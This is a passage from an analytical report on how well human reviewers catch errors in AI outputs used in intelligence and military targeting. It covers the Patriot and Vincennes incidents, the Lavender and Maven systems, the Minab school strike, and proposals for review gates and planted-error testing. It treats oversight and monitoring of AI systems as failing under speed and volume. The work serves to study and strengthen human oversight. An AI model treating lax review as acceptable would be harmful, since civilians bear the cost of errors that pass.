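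Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested the diagnostic reasoning of 50 doctors, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and took 519 seconds per case, while those without it scored 74 per cent and took 565 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which doctors improved whether they used the AI for a first or a second opinion, but again did not clearly beat the AI alone.

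Review gates can be worthwhile even where the model is good, although the analysis might seem to be evidence against them because approving a summary is a decision, while writing one creates content. The analysis relies on an average, which counts every mistake equally. Suppose 12 of the desk's 400 summaries for the day are wrong, and a reviewer corrects seven of them but introduces minor mistakes into ten good ones. That leaves 15 faulty summaries instead of 12, which would count as a loss in these studies. If one of the corrections restored the families to the summary of report 217, the commander would gladly accept the ten minor mistakes.

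People may also be better than models at noticing missing facts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested language models on pairs of clinical notes, one with a planted error and one without. The models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at identifying the note with added or altered content, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.50 to 0.63 at identifying the note with a missing fact. If the same holds for field reports, human reviewers should spend more of their time looking for missing facts than for invented ones.

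### From the clinic to the intelligence desk

The finding most likely to carry over to military use is that wrong advice leads people to make mistakes they would not have made without it. This happened among both caseworkers and doctors, with both planted and natural errors, and a similar effect occurred at a lower rate among the cadets. The size of the effect will differ in military settings, and most of the differences between a clinic and an intelligence desk make review harder at the desk.

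Expertise gives some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Each suggestion was a single category rather than prose, and among the caseworkers, who read text, years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy. A senior analyst would probably catch more errors than a new one, but could not safely work without the source.

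As in the military experiments, nobody would suffer from the participants' mistakes, which could have distorted the results in either direction.

Access to sources is a bigger difference. People defer more to outputs that are hard to verify, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also notes. An intelligence summary may draw on an intercepted call whose transcript the reviewer is not cleared to read. Experiments in which everyone had the source therefore probably overstate how often reviewers would catch errors in such summaries.

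None of these experiments included an opponent trying to mislead the reviewer. The errors were in the model's output, and the underlying case or rule was sound. If the enemy had persuaded the villager at Lower Dravno to lie, an accurate summary of report 217 would repeat the lie, and a reviewer who checked the summary against the report would find no discrepancy. Catching the lie requires other sources and some knowledge of the villager, and these experiments did not measure how well people use either.

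The experiments were also too short to show what happens to a reviewer over weeks. The longer records measure use rather than accuracy. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed ten months of logs from 75 health professionals who received AI drafts of replies to patients. They used 19.4 per cent of the drafts. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* puts the total at more than 55,000 messages, or two or three per person per day. Use tended to decline in a 14-week trial of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

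The participants in these experiments could ignore the tool and do the work themselves, which an analyst with 200 summaries to review before the end of a shift cannot do. No published study seems to have counted the errors that reviewers let through when they approve hundreds of model-written summaries a day for weeks.

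## What is known from military operations

Real operations have the long shifts, impatient superiors and casualties that experiments lack, but they seldom produce a count of errors. Investigations usually begin after a disaster, so they can explain in detail how one wrong output got through, but not how many others the reviewers stopped. Two older cases from air defence did not involve language models, but they are still useful because investigators settled most of the facts.

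### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence missile system whose computer classifies the objects its radar detects. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery tracked a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. The computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the jet appeared to threaten the battery itself.

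The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry. They checked for the coded signal that friendly aircraft send, got no answer and fired, killing both airmen. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it was hard to get a second opinion.

Ten days later another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. This time the computer had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready without realising that the system was in automatic mode, and it fired. The crew thought the system still needed their approval to fire, when they could only intervene to stop it.

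The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control, with new displays and training to support it. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units, so misidentifications were very rare. Laboratory work on rare targets suggests that this rarity made them harder to catch.

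It is less clear how much the Patriot crew's trust in the computer was to blame. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, so nothing on the crew's screens showed that the computer was wrong. A more sceptical crew with the same information and the same minute to decide might also have fired.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the plane as it climbed away from the airport at Bandar Abbas, and had picked up its civilian transponder code. Aegis supplied the height, speed and code, but the crew decided what the aircraft was. They overrode correct data, although they are commonly described as having overridden a correct classification.

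The captain made that decision in under four minutes, during a gun battle with Iranian boats. He relied on his crew's reports that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship, though one officer suggested it might be a commercial flight. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

The Navy's investigators replayed the Aegis recordings and found that the airliner had climbed throughout. They concluded that the crew, under stress, had fitted the data to the attack they expected. It is still unclear why anyone read out a falling altitude. One later explanation is that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a distant US Navy aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have read the wrong plane's altitude. The hypothetical analyst who files a report under the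 wrong Captain Marek makes the same kind of mistake.

Training crews to distrust their machines might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped on the Vincennes, where the crew made mistakes even though the recorded data were correct.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner Local Call published a report on a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspects by comparing them with known militants. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack. Both systems recommended targets for people to approve, though neither appears to be a language model.

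One officer told *+972* that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, handled dozens a day and felt that he added nothing except "a stamp of approval". The main check was whether the target was a man. According to the same article, the army checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand early in the war, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and then stopped requiring officers to examine the intelligence behind each name.

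The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one, and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also denied that the database was a list of people its forces could attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, judge that the early claims were probably incorrect. Their judgment is a reason for caution, but they based it on later reporting, not on the army's records. The officers who spoke to *+972* had used the system, though nobody outside the army can check their accounts. The army has the records, but it also has an obvious interest in how they look. The systems' existence is well established, but the typical review time is not, and one officer's figure of 20 seconds is not enough to establish it for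 the whole army.

If the officer's account is accurate, checking 60 names at 20 seconds each took him only 20 minutes. Unless he had a great deal of other work, he could have spent six minutes on each name and finished in six hours. A more likely reason for the short checks than lack of time is that his commanders had asked for no more.

An army that measures a 10 per cent error rate and uses the list anyway has decided to accept that rate. On a list of 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would be wrongly marked. Most of them would presumably be men, so a reviewer who followed the procedure perfectly would approve them. More reviewers or more time can correct hasty reviews, but only a commander can lower the number of errors that the procedure allows. The legal duty to verify targets applies to the commander's decision as much as to the reviewer's.

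### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. This was the first large war in which American forces used a language model in targeting, according to sources cited in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), a summary of *Washington Post* reporting. Before the attack, the Maven Smart System with Claude had generated hundreds of possible targets, provided their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

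Claude has a smaller role in other accounts. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not create targets directly but worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents, while Maven could suggest targets and help staff set priorities for how to hit them. Of these accounts, only the *Washington Post*'s describes a ranked set of targets, and it does not distinguish Claude's contribution to that set from the rest of Maven's.

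American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. They had hit 5,500 by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). A White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* put the total at more than 13,000 after 38 days, or about 340 a day on average.

People still had to approve each target, and a three-star commander usually gave the final approval. Albergotti adds that reviewers would normally look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If something seemed odd, they would ask for a software comparison of newer and older satellite images.

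The preparation before these approvals had become much faster. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff once needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check it against the operation's aims, and that before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said this speed let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

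So far there are only opinions on whether the reviewers kept pace. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the systems had largely done what their makers built them to do and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argued that commanders were using the systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

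### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reports 156 deaths: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Iranian state media have given higher figures, and the Los Angeles Times reports at least 123 children killed.

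The building had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images show that it later had its own entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency's entry for the building still labelled it a military target, and Central Command used that entry to set the coordinates. The agency's database covers thousands of sites, and each entry has an office responsible for keeping it up to date.

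Officials familiar with the case have described several points at which someone could have caught the mistake.

| Step | What could have revealed the school | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep of the database | An analyst's note about changes at the site | An analyst noticed them as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that did not feed the targeting database |
| Choice of first-day targets | Warnings that entries were badly out of date | Senior commanders went ahead |
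| Verification at Central Command | Recent satellite images | Nobody double-checked the old data |
| Last look before the strike | A comparison of old and new images | No public account shows that anyone asked for one |
| Civilian-harm review | A map of civilian life around the site | The specialist team did not review it |

The most troubling report is that commanders ignored the warnings. Two sources cited in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* says the warnings were in MIDB, the Pentagon's older targeting database, and MARS, its AI-powered successor. If the sources are right, commanders knowingly accepted a risk, as in the *+972* account of Lavender. But the Israeli commanders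 are said to have had a measured error rate, whereas a warning that an entry is old doesn't tell a commander how likely the entry is to be wrong.

In a July letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) refers to the school's place on "lists of verified targets". A planner who saw a target described as verified would have had little reason to ask when someone had last verified it.

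### The official findings so far

By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had concluded that the United States was responsible and that officers had used outdated data. Hegseth then announced a full command investigation under a general from outside Central Command, as Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported. The general submitted findings in April. In testimony to the House of Representatives in May, Cooper linked the damage to an American strike.

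The Pentagon has not released the report. Cohen found that by early July it had not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence on a strike. One official said that the command investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the failures went back years and needed more study. Cohen's sources suspected damage control. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to wait until after the elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and the conclusions were still unpublished on 27 November, according to ABC Color.

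The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. This might not speed things up much, because the 30 days would start only when the department stopped describing the investigation as ongoing.

The most critical official finding came from a UN fact-finding mission, which on 17 September found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission's view that the forces knew of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. The mission is not a court, and its account differs from the leaks in one respect. It found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas the American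 officials describe an old entry for a fixed military building. Both could be true, but a reviewer would check a person's whereabouts and a building's use against different evidence.

### Did AI output play a part?

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, according to UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*. The Pentagon does not seem to have answered publicly.

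In early reports, officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and a former defence official told the *Washington Post* that the site had probably been on a target list for years. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts who had missed changes in the satellite images, and he argues that AI would have been less likely to make that mistake. A similar error occurred in 1999, long before language models. The CIA gave the Air Force the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, based partly on old maps, and planners assumed that the CIA had verified it. As a result, the Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

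In September the Los Angeles Times added accounts from officials directly involved in the investigation. They said the site went into Maven with its old classification and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. They also said some staff at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials were unsure why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

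These accounts conflict less than they seem to. No public evidence suggests that a model invented the target or misread a document about it. The false information was in the database before any model processed it. But if staff assumed the data was sound because Maven gave no warning, they made an error of omission, and the software contributed to it even though it worked as designed. A person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and that the function has already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the existing reviews were not enough.

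Nobody has published what Maven displayed about the school, or whether it showed the databases' warnings. It is also not known whether Claude summarised the file. If it did, it would have needed access to the separate system that held the analyst's 2019 note in order to mention it.

The strike also shows that checking an output against its source is not always enough. In the hypothetical case of report 217, a reviewer could find the missing families by opening the source. But at Minab, a reviewer who compared Maven's output with the database entry would have found that they matched. Only newer evidence, such as a recent image or an internet search, would have revealed the school.

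### Civilian-harm staff and the September hearing

The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists used to look for that kind of evidence. They map where civilians live, estimate how many are present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Their review was not mandatory, but it had become routine. Hegseth cut the teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's went from ten people to one, though it later got a few back. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that commanders had also decided not to involve the group in planning. It is uncertain whether the specialists would have noticed the school.

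Hegseth cut the Pentagon's civilian protection programme after a 2025 poll in which all the top commanders wanted to keep it intact, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the department also scrapped a records database and built an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Assessments drafted by an AI assistant need human review, and there are now fewer staff to do it. The department's inspector general reviewed the civilian-harm work in May 2026, and by August the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration.

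At a congressional hearing on 16 September, the day before the UN mission published its findings, critics warned that targeting with AI may move faster than people can authenticate the targets, Oliverio reported. Cooper had promised in March that humans would make the final decision. The critics doubted that this amounts to control, and the strike on Minab supports their doubt because people had approved that target.

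### Why outsiders cannot measure these gates

One terrible error in 13,000 targets isn't enough to judge how good the reviewers were. Suppose outsiders established that American forces had mistakenly struck 13 civilian buildings. The reviewers might have received 13 mistaken nominations and stopped none, or received 1,300 and stopped all but 13. Their detection rate would be zero in the first case and 99 per cent in the second. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know which nominations the reviewers rejected and why.

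The override rate, or the share of nominations that reviewers reject, would help show whether review works. If reviewers rejected almost none of thousands of nominations, either the list was extraordinarily good or they were approving targets without scrutiny, and checking a random sample could show which. Neither the American nor the Israeli military has published such a rate. The anomalies that Palantir's new function has caught can't be turned into a rate either, because nobody has said how many targets it examined or how many alarms were false.

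The reported figures also don't give the review time for each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel and some targets had been on file for years, so a given target may have had hours of review or none. The reported cut from hours to minutes applies to preparing the list, not to the time that any reviewer spent on the school.

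| Case | Time for the human decision | Override rate | Record of what people saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Under four minutes | Does not apply to a single decision | Aegis recordings, which the Navy's investigators used |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About a minute | Not published | A British inquiry's reconstruction |
| Lavender | About 20 seconds, by one officer's disputed account | Not published | Not published |
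| Maven in Iran | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Casualty figures are a poor measure of how well human review works. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in American operations in Somalia, where harm rose after the AI was introduced. This finding is a useful check on claims that AI makes strikes more precise. But casualties also depend on how many strikes a commander orders, where they fall and what the rules allow, so a rise in deaths cannot show whether reviewers became better or worse at catching errors.

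In the Vincennes case, crew members sincerely but wrongly remembered that the aircraft was descending, and without the recordings investigators would have had little besides their testimony. For Gaza and Iran, testimony is nearly all that outsiders have. Most of it is anonymous, and some comes from people with a reason to blame or defend the software.

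## Ways to make review catch more errors

A unit can learn much more about its own review gate than outsiders can, because it controls what its reviewers see and can plant errors to count how many they catch. Most of the evidence on how to improve review comes from medicine, airport security and online experiments. Some popular features, including explanations and highlighted sources, can lead people to accept more wrong answers.

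### Recording a judgment before seeing the model's

An analyst who reads the summary first may check the field report only for what the summary mentions. To prevent this, the software can show the report alone and reveal the summary only after the analyst has noted what matters. For report 217, the note might be "hearsay, Marek's company maybe at mill, two families in cellar". The analyst would then see at once that the summary omits the families.

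*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites evidence that making people commit to an answer first reduces automation bias more reliably than giving them explanations. It also cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three designs meant to make them think harder did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases either before or after seeing an AI's answer. Doctors who diagnosed first had a final score of 82 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. That gap could be chance, since the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points. Diagnosing first took 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds excluding the six doctors who did not follow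 the instructions. The AI alone scored nearly 90 per cent and the researchers planted no errors in its answers, so the trial gives little idea of how much diagnosing first helps when the AI is wrong.

When the doctor went first, the AI usually received the doctor's notes along with the case. In a sample of these cases, its supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. The desk's model should therefore write its summary without access to the analyst's note.

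Writing the note might add a minute to a six-minute check, and reviewers may resent it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites a finding that the designs that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A tired analyst could type "nothing unusual" 80 times a day, so this design suits a small number of important summaries better than the whole queue.

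### Links from each claim to its source

Linking each sentence of the summary to the relevant passage in the report saves the reviewer from searching for that passage. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested a similar aid, in which the model highlighted facts in a question and the matching facts in its answer. They gave 63 students up to two minutes to judge whether each answer was right. With highlights, the average time fell from 62 to 47 seconds, and the share of correct answers the students recognised rose from 79 to 84 per cent. But the share of wrong answers they caught fell from 72 to 55 per cent.

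If 3 per cent of answers were wrong, as in the invented desk example, highlights would raise the share of correct judgments from about 79 to 84 per cent, but reviewers would miss more errors. A unit that measured only overall accuracy would adopt them. Highlights would do little harm in a queue too long to finish, because faster reviewers would check a third more items and catch about as many errors per hour. In a target file, where somebody checks every item anyway, reviewers would catch fewer errors and could not make up for it by checking more items.

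Highlights also draw attention to what the model used, which in report 217 leaves out the families. A designer could instead highlight the sentences the summary doesn't use. This seems worth testing, since dropped facts are the hardest errors to find.

Links to outside sources worked better in an experiment with 308 American adults, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). The researchers chose yes-or-no questions that most people get wrong, and participants answered them with help from a model that was sometimes wrong.

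| Shown with the model's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Average time when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 63 seconds |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 83 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 86 seconds |

Showing participants sources reduced their agreement with wrong answers by ten points and added about half a minute. When they saw sources without an explanation, they opened at least one only about 28 per cent of the time, so a screen that opened the passage automatically might help more.

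Links to source passages can be wrong. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports that between 11 and 57 per cent of citations from commercial models were invented, depending on the model. Software can confirm that a linked passage exists in the field report, but a person has to judge whether it supports the sentence.

### Explanations and stated confidence

In the same experiment, adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of the sources' benefit. Explanations made people agree with the model more often whether it was right or wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that explanations increased reliance mainly on wrong predictions and did not improve accuracy.

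According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem unaided. The most useful explanation for a summary is therefore probably the original passage. A paragraph on why the model placed Marek's company at the mill would only add text to check.

Evidence is mixed on whether showing people a model's confidence helps them judge its answers. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of housing estimates in which confidence scores helped people judge when to trust the model. But *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy from uncertainty scores when 192 people answered medical questions with a model that was wrong half the time. Some people saw a score for the whole answer, some for each reasoning step and some for each word.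 Scores for each word made people agree with the model more often, and scores for each step made them check less themselves.

A confidence score is especially easy to misread in intelligence work. A model may assign 95 per cent confidence to its report of the villager's claim, but that score measures whether the claim was reported correctly, not whether it is true. If the desk uses such scores at all, it should use them to choose extra summaries for checking, without showing the scores to the reviewer.

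### A second reviewer who cannot see the first decision

Under this design, two analysts receive the same report and summary, and neither can see the other's decision. If they disagree, the shift leader settles it. Hiding the decisions removes the temptation to relax after seeing a colleague's approval, which in the earlier example reduced the pair's detection rate from 84 to 68 per cent. Those figures were calculated from invented rates, and no published trial seems to have measured the effect on summaries written by a language model. Each summary takes twice as much staff time.

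The desk's two analysts will catch more errors if they review in different ways. The AI reviewers that Litvak tested found different errors, but they all missed the same deleted passages. One analyst could check the summary sentence by sentence, while the other reads only the field report and lists what a commander would need from it. That list would probably include the families in the cellar.

### Known-error testing

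Real threats in baggage are so rare that an airport cannot tell from ordinary screening whether a screener would spot one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray images of 1 to 4 per cent of bags. If the screener reports the fake threat, the software records a hit and reveals the test, and otherwise it records a miss.

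Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed data on 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who found more of these images also found more of the items that testers tried to smuggle past them. But they found a smaller share of the smuggled items (79 per cent) than of the planted images, so a unit's score on planted errors probably somewhat overstates how well it catches real ones.

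In a study cited by Buser and colleagues, airport X-ray screeners thought that about a third of the planted threat images were unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could undermine the method. Screeners may also learn to recognise old images, so Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easy ones once the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent. The US Transportation Security Administration regularly adds images based on new intelligence and adjusts its training to what officers miss, according to its *Covert Testing*.

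At the intelligence desk, someone outside the review team would pair real reports with wrong summaries. The best errors to plant are those the desk's model has made before, such as a dropped "possibly", a missing last line or a mix-up between the two Captain Mareks. The software must withdraw each planted summary as soon as the reviewer has decided on it, so that a missed error never enters the database. It should then show the reviewer the error.

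Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors. The estimated detection rate, d, is 30/50, or 60 per cent. With n planted errors, its 95 per cent margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(d × (1 − d) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.14

The true detection rate is probably between 46 and 74 per cent. That range is narrow enough to distinguish effective review from automatic approval, but too wide to show whether a new screen has raised detection from 60 to 70 per cent. With 200 planted errors, the margin of error falls from 14 points to 7.

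The formula fails when the result is close to 0 or 100 per cent. If the reviewers catch all 50 errors, it gives a margin of zero, although a team with a true catch rate of 94 per cent would catch all 50 about one time in twenty. The margin also covers only chance, not the possibility that planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. If ten of the 50 are dropped facts, the margin for that type can reach 30 points, so the desk would need several months of results to judge how well reviewers catch them.

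Judging individual reviewers takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough to roughly separate stronger screeners from weaker ones. An average of 214 were needed to reach the reliability that experts recommend when results affect someone's job.

### Override rates, review times and logs

Without planted errors, a supervisor can't tell from the override rate alone how well a reviewer detects errors. Two analysts with the same override rate can have very different detection rates, as the example of the 30 changed summaries showed. But the override rate sets an upper limit on the share of errors a reviewer catches. If 3 per cent of summaries are wrong and a reviewer changes only 1 per cent, that reviewer catches at most a third of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, argues that someone who never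 overrides a machine known to make errors is not really reviewing it.

Review time is also only a partial measure of how carefully an analyst checked a summary. An analyst who approves one in four seconds cannot have compared it with the report, but a six-minute review doesn't prove that the analyst did so, because the time may have gone to reading a persuasive explanation. In the experiment on persuasive explanations, the most extreme version slowed people down considerably without improving their decisions.

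A useful log must connect each decision to what later turned out to be true. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording the kind of human review an output received, how much AI helped with it, and what defects people found, how serious they were and when they were discovered. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, adds the reasons for each override. The desk should also keep the model's version, the exact text on the reviewer's screen and any note the reviewer wrote beforehand. If an error surfaces a month later, an investigator could see whether the reviewer had the report open.

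### Training and the Australian draft procedures

Kahn and colleagues compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and recommended qualification standards to ensure that users understand a system's limits. General AI training may not be enough. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

Reviewers may miss more errors if a tool's first outputs are all correct. In the mammogram experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, the system's first ten suggestions were correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists followed many of the wrong ones. A course that demonstrates a summarising tool only on examples it gets right could likewise lead analysts to accept its errors. Trainers should include real errors from the first day. They should also have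 analysts regularly summarise reports without the model, so that they keep the skill they need to check it.

Units also need procedures for moments when there is little time to think. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, offers five draft procedures for strikes recommended by an AI system. They are examples for units to adapt, not doctrine.

| Draft procedure | What the unit does | Likely effect on review |
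|---|---|---|
| Call-and-response | The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each | Exposes missing information, but may give the score too much weight |
| Bias flag | Staff mark recommendations whose data came from a partner or an unknown source, or whose model has recently changed | Adds documentation and a later review, but does not stop the strike |
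| Second pair of eyes | A second authority must approve strikes above a set level of risk | Depends on whether that person sees the evidence and decides independently |
| Legal officer's script | The legal officer asks five questions about the target, civilian harm, data and authority | Can send staff back to evidence that did not come from the AI |
| After-action trigger | The unit records the model, its confidence, the checks and any flags after an AI-derived strike | Helps with later strikes |

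The legal script is the most promising because its first question is whether the unit can identify the target as lawful "independent of the AI". But in the article's scenario, the commander has 90 seconds to decide and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. Nobody can open five field reports in that time, so the script works only if someone has already checked them. None of the procedures measures how many bad recommendations people stop, but a unit could measure this by planting bad recommendations during an exercise.

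### Whether a warning label changes what readers do

Nobody seems to have tested whether a border warning that an image is fully machine-generated changes how readers treat it. The closest evidence is about chatbots. Villavicencio and colleagues note that people often accept wrong answers even though the major chatbots all carry warnings. But they also cite one study in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced over-trust, and another in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

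Labels probably influence some readers, especially if they are specific and uncommon. The West Point cadets, for example, were more willing to change their answers when the adviser was described as well tested. But a reader who takes a warning label seriously still needs the original image and the skill to interpret it. Labels may also make unlabelled products look safer than they are if the person who approved those products only skimmed them.

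An agency could test its label by sending the same flawed product to two groups of analysts, labeling it for only one group, and counting how many analysts in each group question the product.

### Three levels of review at the intelligence desk

The desk's two reviewers have 16 hours a day for 400 summaries, so they cannot check every one properly. Research on radiologists supports dividing the work between people and AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists combined AI predictions with their own information so poorly that it was usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

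Reviewers may never look at the lower levels again. The ICO found that hiring managers with many applications were unlikely to review candidates whom software had scored low. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food assistance. When reviewers checked only the cases that AI had flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target error rate under less favourable assumptions and 21 under more favourable ones. Reviewing unflagged cases as well raised these numbers to 24 and 27.

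The software should sort by searching the original reports for words such as "families" or "school", rather than by using the model's summaries, because the summary of report 217 contains no sign of civilians. When someone first wants to use a routine summary in a target file, staff should fully check the summary and any link between records on which the target depends.

In the plan below, 60 summaries a day go through a full gate, where two reviewers work separately and each spend six minutes on every summary. This takes 12 of the 16 hours. The reviewers spend three more hours on a random sample of 30 routine summaries and the last hour on ten planted errors.

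| Level | Summaries a day | Wrong | Caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gate: possible targets, civilians, positions of friendly troops | 60 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Sampling: routine reports on the enemy | 280 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| No gate: weather, supplies and administration | 60 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Total | 400 | 12 | 2.1 | 9.9 |

The total is higher than the 7.7 errors that pass now, partly because the reviewers no longer skim the rest. If they still skimmed it and caught 20 per cent of the errors there, about 8.1 would pass. But among the 60 most important summaries, the number of errors that pass falls from about 1.15 a day to 0.29, or from eight a week to two. The other summaries should be clearly marked as unchecked.

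The second reviewer spends six hours a day at the full gate and stops an extra 0.43 errors. The same reviewer could stop 1.08 errors by spending those hours on routine summaries. The second review is therefore worthwhile only if an error at the full gate does at least 2.5 times as much harm as an error in a routine summary. That is easy to accept when the result could be an air strike. If the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the second stops fewer extra errors, and the harm ratio would have to be higher.

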